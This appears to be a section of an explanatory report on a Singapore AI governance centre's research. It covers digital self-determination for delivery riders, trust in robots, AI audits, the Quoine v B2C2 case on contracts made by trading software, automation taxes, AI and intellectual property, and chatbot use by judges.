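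A meal-delivery app can record each rider's location, completed and refused orders, customer ratings and pay, and compare them with every other rider's. Under Singapore's data protection law, riders can already ask for their own personal data and an account of how the company has used it in the past year. But they have to know to ask, and one rider's records won't show whether the app gives other riders better jobs.

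Findlay, in *Driving Digital Self-determination*, sets out eight "drivers" for putting the idea into practice. They came out of the open finance project, but they can be applied to the rider roughly as follows:

1. The platform identifies everyone with an interest in the data and keeps a register of them, because it has the most power over the data.
2. It tells riders what it holds and how it uses the data or plans to, and logs how it has met this duty.
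3. The two sides agree on contact people and on how quickly each must reply.
4. Each side says what it can offer. The platform might offer information, for example, and riders might check their data for errors or agree to further uses.
5. They can appoint a data steward, who makes sure that the platform regularly accounts for what it does.
6. They try to settle disagreements early, through negotiation or mediation.

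The rider could then ask what the average hourly pay in the area is, how ratings affect who gets which orders, and which companies receive the location data. The rider might also object to a particular use of the data, or ask for something in return. If the platform refused, the rider would turn first to the steward. Findlay also wants the state to monitor the arrangement and intervene if necessary, but doesn't say which agency would do this or what penalties it could impose.

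This gap leaves the scheme open to a serious objection, because much of it depends on the platform to keep the register and hand over the information, and the platform benefits from knowing more than its riders do. Findlay expects some companies to resist, and replies that they may be wrong to assume that openness will cost them money. Open access should mean fewer disputes, and companies that reject it can expect more outside regulation. Findlay compares the cost of compliance to that of compulsory licensing, which requires patent holders to let others use their inventions. Patent holders had worried about losing income, but Findlay says the market became livelier and more varied, which made up for the loss.

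Findlay gives no figures for this, and the comparison arguably supports the other side. Compulsory licensing works because the law compels the patent holder, while digital self-determination starts from voluntary agreement. State oversight is the better answer to the objection. But if the rider's position depends on oversight, the regulator needs enforceable rules about what platforms must disclose, and those rules would be much like the legal rights that digital self-determination was supposed to move beyond.

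The Centre's researchers came to place more weight on workers acting together. In 2020, Findlay and Seah looked for an alternative to older approaches such as collective bargaining. By October 2021, in *Data Reuse and its Impacts on Digital Labour Platforms*, Choo and Findlay saw organising as a way for gig workers to assert their own priorities for data. They thought organising would not be enough unless public campaigns told people how companies reuse their data.

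Singapore has since strengthened workers' representation, though no one has shown that these papers led to the change. In November 2022 the government accepted an advisory committee's recommendations on insurance, representation and retirement savings for platform workers, and the resulting law took effect in January 2025. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Folk tradecrafts black boxes and caches* welcomed the recommendations but warned that the opaque algorithms that manage the work still needed attention. A platform work association can now negotiate for its members, and could ask for the kind of aggregated data that Findlay and Seah wanted workers to have.

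In October 2021 the Centre formed an international network on digital self-determination with the Swiss foreign ministry, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and two other university groups. The network's *What is Digital Self-Determination?* lists a featured publication that uses the idea as a framework for governing AI. Remolina has applied the idea to credit scoring, arguing in Singapore Management University's *Navigating digital societies* that, together with good data governance, it could help correct imbalances in society.

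### Robots, audits and the public

The AI in Community initiative similarly focused on participation in the design of AI. Several of the Centre's researchers also wrote about trust in 2021. Findlay and Willow Wong published a paper on emotion in trust and regulation in June, and *Robots in Community* in September.

Wong and Findlay then joined Wenxi Zhang to write *Trust in robotics* (2022), which the SMU Centre for Digital Law lists among its publications. Earlier researchers had distinguished the trust people bring to a machine from the trust they learn by using it. Zhang, Wong and Findlay described trust as a decision made in several stages, and paid more attention to people's circumstances and community. On this view, making a robot more reliable won't necessarily make people trust it. In the smart-home trial, a more accurate sensor would not have won the trust of the elderly residents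 who disliked being treated as vulnerable.

The model is conceptual. It gives designers a reason to consult people before installing a robot and to keep listening to them afterwards. Testing whether trust develops in these stages would require experiments or long observation of people living with robots.

Zhang and Wong returned to public trust with Sharanya Shanmugam, Jason Grant Allen and Olivia Xu in *Auditing AI for Whom?*, which the Centre published in January 2024. An AI audit checks a system against a set of standards. They ask whose trust an audit should serve, and recommend a community-centred approach. The question matters in Singapore because companies that use AI Verify test their own systems. The results may reassure their managers and business customers, but a resident whose application the system rejected may want to know other things, such as whether it makes more mistakes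 about people like them and how to challenge the decision.

Zhang and colleagues write of "rebuilding" public trust, which implies that Singapore has lost some. The TraceTogether affair makes this plausible, but Ong and Loo's survey can't confirm it, because it measured people's concerns only once, before the pandemic. Researchers would have to repeat the same questions over several years to show a decline, and compare trust in systems with and without community-centred audits to show that the audits help. CDL's online repository lists neither kind of study. Its four entries for 2025 and 2026 are all about digital trade, although the repository leaves out some of CDL's work.

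## What did its research say about how existing law should treat AI?

When the PDPC wrote the Model Framework, it left legal liability, intellectual property and jobs to the Centre and other forums. In its legal papers, the Centre mostly tries to fit AI into existing rules. For example, an old doctrine about mistakes could settle disputes over contracts that software makes, and the ordinary tax deduction for business equipment could be used to slow the replacement of workers.

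The Centre for AI & Data Governance also lists papers on particular industries. Chen Siyuan wrote about liability for autonomous vehicles, Aurelio Gurrea-Martínez and Wan Wai Yee wrote about robo-advisers (programs that give investment advice), and Remolina wrote about open banking, a narrower form of open finance.

### Contracts made by software

To form a contract, each party must appear to a reasonable observer to intend to be bound. This test is harder to apply when software chooses the terms, because both parties may be unaware that the contract exists. The Singapore Court of Appeal decided the country's main case on this problem, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, in 2020. The case arose from 13 cryptocurrency trades on 19 April 2017.

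B2C2, a trading company, used a program to trade on an exchange that Quoine operated. That day the program sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, at a price of 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin each. The market rate was around 0.04, so the ether was really worth about 12 bitcoin. Nobody had decided to trade at 250 times the market rate. It happened in four steps:

1. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own orders. Quoine's program did about 98 per cent of the market-making on the exchange, meaning that it continually offered to buy and sell so that other people could trade.
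2. Without new orders from Quoine, the exchange slowly ran out of offers. Its software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
3. B2C2's program normally worked out its prices from other traders' orders. When it found too few, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin, which its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had entered so that it would never stop running.
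4. B2C2's offers were now the cheapest left, so the exchange matched them with the two customers' orders.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's own terms said that a filled order was irreversible.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. If the other party only ought to have known, a court can still set the contract aside, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably. Two programs had made these contracts while no one was watching, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

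Four of the five judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour could be traced to his choices. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and whether he had acted to exploit that. They considered the whole period from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had entered the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and had thought such trades unlikely. He also didn't know about Quoine's error, so the defence failed.

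The majority also found no mistake about a term of the contracts. Both sides' programs had worked exactly as written, and the customers' mistake was assuming the exchange would work properly. Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract, though it defeated B2C2's separate claim that it had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2.

The court had appointed Goh Yihan as an independent adviser in a personal capacity. Goh was still the Centre's director when the court heard the appeal in October 2019. In the ruling, the majority said that examining the programmer's knowledge was consistent with the approach Goh had advocated.

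Vincent Ooi, a lecturer at the law school, had written about the same problem before either the trial court or the Court of Appeal ruled. In a paper for the Centre, Ooi (2019), in *Contracts Formed by Software*, compared three ways of holding people to contracts that their software makes:

- **Software as a mere tool.** The user is bound by whatever the software does. Ooi thought this too harsh, since it covers every malfunction.
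- **Software as an agent.** The software makes contracts for its user, as an employee might. Ooi rejected this because it gives software characteristics that it doesn't have.
- **Consent in advance.** The parties agree beforehand to accept any contract that their chosen software makes within set limits. Ooi preferred this, and would use the law of mistake to deal with unintended results.

Under Ooi's approach, a party can rely on what the other side's software offers unless it has reason to believe the other side has made a material error. Ooi argued that this keeps contracts certain without letting anyone take undue advantage of a mistake.

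The majority agreed with much of this. They also held that people can be bound by contracts they have never seen, at least while the software stays within its programmed limits, and treated mistake as the possible ground for escaping them. But Ooi counted an unintended consequence of software as a mistake, while the majority required a mistake about a contract term and found none, because the programs had done what their programmers told them to. Ooi's test is also easier to meet, because it requires that a party had reason to suspect an error but doesn't separately require unconscionable conduct.

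Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine undo the trades. He asked what Boonen would have thought if he had known the circumstances of the trades. Any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2 itself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen knew afterwards. The parties had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to review the results, and the majority saw no reason for a court to add one. Certainty matters in a fast market, where a buyer may resell within seconds. Mance's answer was that a judge asked to set a contract aside on equitable grounds can refuse if doing so would harm an innocent third party.

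After the appeal, Ooi sided with Mance. In *Rethinking mistake in the age of algorithms*, Ooi and Soh (2020) argued that for some kinds of software it may be impossible to find anyone with the knowledge that the majority's test requires. This is a serious weakness in the test. Suppose a company's AI agent negotiates the price of office furniture and agrees to sell a S$500 desk for S$5. The programmer never chose that price and couldn't have predicted it, so a court will learn very little by examining the programmer's state of mind. The court can still answer Mance's question, because a person who sees the price can tell that it is probably an error.

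As of 2026, the majority's decision is still an authority from Singapore's highest court, but its reasoning concerned deterministic programs. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* describes how hard it is for a party to prove what the other side knew when an unpredictable AI made the contract. In a 2025 article in the *University of New South Wales Law Journal*, Cheong and Zou propose adapting the law of unconscionable conduct to deal with such cases. The United Nations' trade law commission has also published a model law on automated contracting, though model laws have no force until a country enacts them.

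Singapore's regulators are considering who is liable when an AI agent causes loss. According to the consultancy Access Partnership, an IMDA discussion paper suggests that both the firms that deploy agents and those that supply tools and platforms for them could be liable. For now, a company can reduce its risk with clear contract terms. Quoine had posted a notice that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice wasn't part of its contract with B2C2.

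### Taxing automation

Ooi's other paper for the Centre, *Taxation of Automation and Artificial Intelligence as a Tool of Labour Policy* (2019), written with Glendon Goh, proposed using tax to slow automation where it would otherwise put many people out of work quickly. The tax would also raise money to support and retrain those who lost their jobs. When a company replaces its workers with machines, it keeps the savings, while the workers and the state pay for retraining and unemployment. Economists call costs imposed on others in this way negative externalities.

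They had a narrow group of industries in mind. Cash machines took over only some of a bank teller's work, and tellers could move to other customer service jobs. A self-driving truck could take over a driver's whole job, and many drivers have few other job skills. Existing tax systems can make this worse, because many countries let companies deduct equipment purchases but charge them payroll taxes for employing people.

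Ooi and Goh began with carbon pricing, where a company pays for each tonne it emits. An automation tax of this type needs something that officials can measure, and that rises in step with the harm to workers. They tested several candidates and rejected them all:

| What the tax would be based on | Why Ooi and Goh rejected it |
|---|---|
| Layoffs due to automation | Officials can't easily separate automation from other causes, and companies could time their layoffs to coincide with a downturn |
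| Ratios of capital or labour to profit or revenue | Some industries need far more equipment than others, and comparing a company only with its competitors ignores how it has changed |
| The cost of the equipment | A self-driving vehicle may cost little more than an ordinary one, and cheap software can do a great deal of work |
| What the equipment is able to do | A company may use only part of its capacity |
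| The value that automation adds | It is hard to separate from the value that staff add, and some of it, such as an internet search engine's, could never have come from human workers |

Ooi and Goh proposed instead to slow the depreciation of machines that replace workers. A company that buys a machine normally can't deduct the full price from its taxable income at once, but has to spread the deduction over the machine's working life. Governments already set the rate for each type of asset in published schedules, and often speed up the deductions to encourage investment.

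Take a machine that costs S$1 million and lasts ten years, in a company that pays Singapore's 17 per cent corporate tax. If the company deducts S$100,000 a year, it saves S$170,000 in tax over the ten years. The government could discourage the purchase in several ways:

- **Decelerated depreciation** might spread the deductions over twenty years. The company would eventually save the same amount, but would wait longer for it.
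- **Reduced depreciation** might allow the company to deduct only half the price, which would cut the saving to S$85,000.
- **Reverse depreciation** would allow no deduction and treat part of the price as income. If that part were 10 per cent, the company would pay an extra S$17,000 in tax.

The government would also have to decide which machines replace workers and which help them. One option is to allow a company larger deductions if its workforce grew that year and smaller ones if it shrank. The other is for a panel of experts to classify types of equipment. Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy blog, describes the second option in its summary of the published article. Economists and scientists would estimate how many jobs each technology might displace and update the list as conditions change.

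The main objection is that the tax could destroy the jobs it was meant to protect. Automation lowers costs, so it may help a company keep customers it would otherwise lose to foreign competitors, and so keep employing the rest of its staff. A company might also move abroad to avoid the tax. This objection is one reason Ooi and Goh reject a tax modelled on carbon pricing. But they argue that changes to depreciation would cost only profitable companies more, and that the countries best equipped for highly automated production would have similar reasons to discourage it. They still expect governments to use the measure in only a few cases.

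Their proposal also has a problem they had identified in other designs. They rejected the cost of equipment as a basis for the tax because it is a poor measure of how many workers the equipment replaces, but the value of a depreciation deduction depends on that same cost. A schedule with different rates for different machines would help with robots and trucks, but much less with a company that replaces office workers with a cheap AI subscription, which it would probably deduct as an ordinary running expense. They relied on research showing that tax changes strongly affect investment in long-lived assets, and subscriptions aren't assets of that kind.

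Singapore has not adopted an automation tax. Its tax law lets companies write off computers and certain automation equipment in a single year, the kind of incentive that Ooi and Goh would reverse for machines that replace workers.

### Authors, inventors and training data

The Centre's website lists a 2020 paper by Martin Miernicki and Irene Ng on AI and moral rights. Moral rights are an author's personal rights, chiefly to receive credit for a work and to object if someone distorts it. Most writers on AI and copyright had concentrated on who may earn money from a work. Miernicki and Ng asked whether anyone should hold moral rights in what an AI produces, and considered the system, its creator and its users. The system is a poor candidate because moral rights exist to protect the author's personality. Miernicki and Ng also discussed alternatives, such as a separate form of attribution right.

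Government agencies were more involved in the Centre's later work on intellectual property. In 2022 it published *Conversations at the IP and AI Interface*, a four-week study of how people in the field saw Singapore's rules. The Intellectual Property Office of Singapore (IPOS) and IMDA had commissioned the study, according to Singapore Management University (2022). In February 2024, IPOS and the Centre launched *When Code Creates*, a report of about 100 pages. In it, IPOS and CAIDG (2024) compared how the major legal systems deal with questions such as whether the law should recognise an AI as an author or inventor. The report surveyed the options to help readers follow the debate.

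The SMU Centre for Digital Law (CDL) continued this work with the colloquium that Google supported. It describes three workshops, focused on the Asia-Pacific, where academics and practitioners from different sides of the debate were to share their experience and agree on which questions most needed research.

The government has since set out its own position in MinLaw and IPOS's *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore’s Intellectual Property Regime* (2026), which ran from 26 August to 22 October. Its starting point is that authors and inventors must be human. A person can have copyright in a work made with AI if the final result reflects enough of that person's creativity, but nobody has copyright in what an AI generates by itself. IPOS also rejected a patent application that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor.

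It is less clear how much a person has to contribute. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of copyright subsistence in light of generative AI* (2026) points out that a prompt influences a model's output but doesn't fully control it, and that the same prompt can give different results. A user might therefore own copyright in a carefully written prompt but not in the picture the model makes from it. The government asked for views on how to recognise and prove the human contribution to such works.

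Singapore's copyright law is unusually favourable to developers training AI. Since 2021 the Copyright Act has allowed people to copy works for computational data analysis, which includes machine learning. The Centre wanted Parliament to imitate this exception in data protection law. Some people argued that the copyright exception couldn't cover generative AI, which came into wide use later and produces new works as well as analysing old ones. But MinLaw and IPOS say it covers both generative AI and commercial training.

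Developers must still have lawful access to the works. A newspaper can put its articles behind a paywall, and a developer who bypasses it loses the exception's protection. But if the newspaper sells a developer access under a contract with a term that simply forbids AI training, that term is void. A robots.txt file, which website owners use to ask automated programs not to copy their pages, isn't legally binding either. The consultation asked whether the law should say more clearly when a breach of contract makes access unlawful.

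The exception covers only training. If a model later reproduces a protected work, the courts must decide who is responsible, and could consider the developer, the company that deployed the model and the user. The consultation raised a newer problem for patents. An invention must be new to be patented, but people can use AI to publish huge numbers of technical descriptions, some of them speculative or wrong. If patent examiners count these as earlier publications, they might refuse a patent to someone who has made the invention work.

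### Courts and public administration

In *AI at the Bench* (2024), Nydia Remolina and David Socol de la Osa examined examples of judges in Colombia, Mexico, Peru and India consulting chatbots while deciding cases. They accepted that generative AI might make courts faster and justice easier to obtain, but worried that it could bring errors and bias into a judgment, and that nobody would be able to explain how it had affected the result. They proposed a framework for responsible use, in which AI supports a judge's reasoning but doesn't replace it.

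A chatbot's errors are more dangerous when a judge relies on it than when a lawyer does. If a lawyer cites a case that a chatbot invented, the other side can check the citation and the judge can reject it. If the judge relies on the chatbot, the losing party may have to appeal to correct the error, and may never learn where it came from.

Singapore's courts issued a guide on generative AI that took effect in October 2024. Under it, lawyers and people who represent themselves may use AI to prepare court documents, but they are responsible for the contents and may not use AI to create evidence. They don't have to disclose using it unless the court asks. The guide is for people who appear before the courts, so it doesn't address the question Remolina and Socol de la Osa raised about judges.

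CDL's anonymisation study is about a more limited use of language models. It examines whether they can anonymise case files and court decisions safely and reliably. Counting the names a model misses would only partly test this, because a reader may recognise someone from an unusual job or injury. But removing every such detail could leave a judgment no longer useful for research.

The SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Operationalising “Responsible Artificial Intelligence” (RAI) in Public Administration (Tier 1 Project)* is about official decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Governments and companies have published many ethical principles for AI, but few of them explain how to build a system that complies. The project describes a gap between these principles, existing legal remedies and technical standards. Lawyers from the centre are working on the project with software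 engineers from another SMU research centre.

The researchers plan to turn broad legal duties into specific requirements that software can check, then build prototypes. For example, a duty to hear from applicants might become a rule that the system can't refuse a claim until the applicant has had two weeks to respond. Other duties are harder to translate. Software can check whether a refusal letter contains reasons, but a person has to judge whether they are good.

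The project also considers how staff use and supervise the system, and whether remedies such as judicial review need to change. In judicial review, a court examines whether an official decision was lawful. Such remedies are especially important in Singapore, where the data protection law doesn't bind public agencies. Someone who wants to challenge a decision that an agency made with AI has to rely largely on these general remedies, and may first have to find out that the agency used AI.
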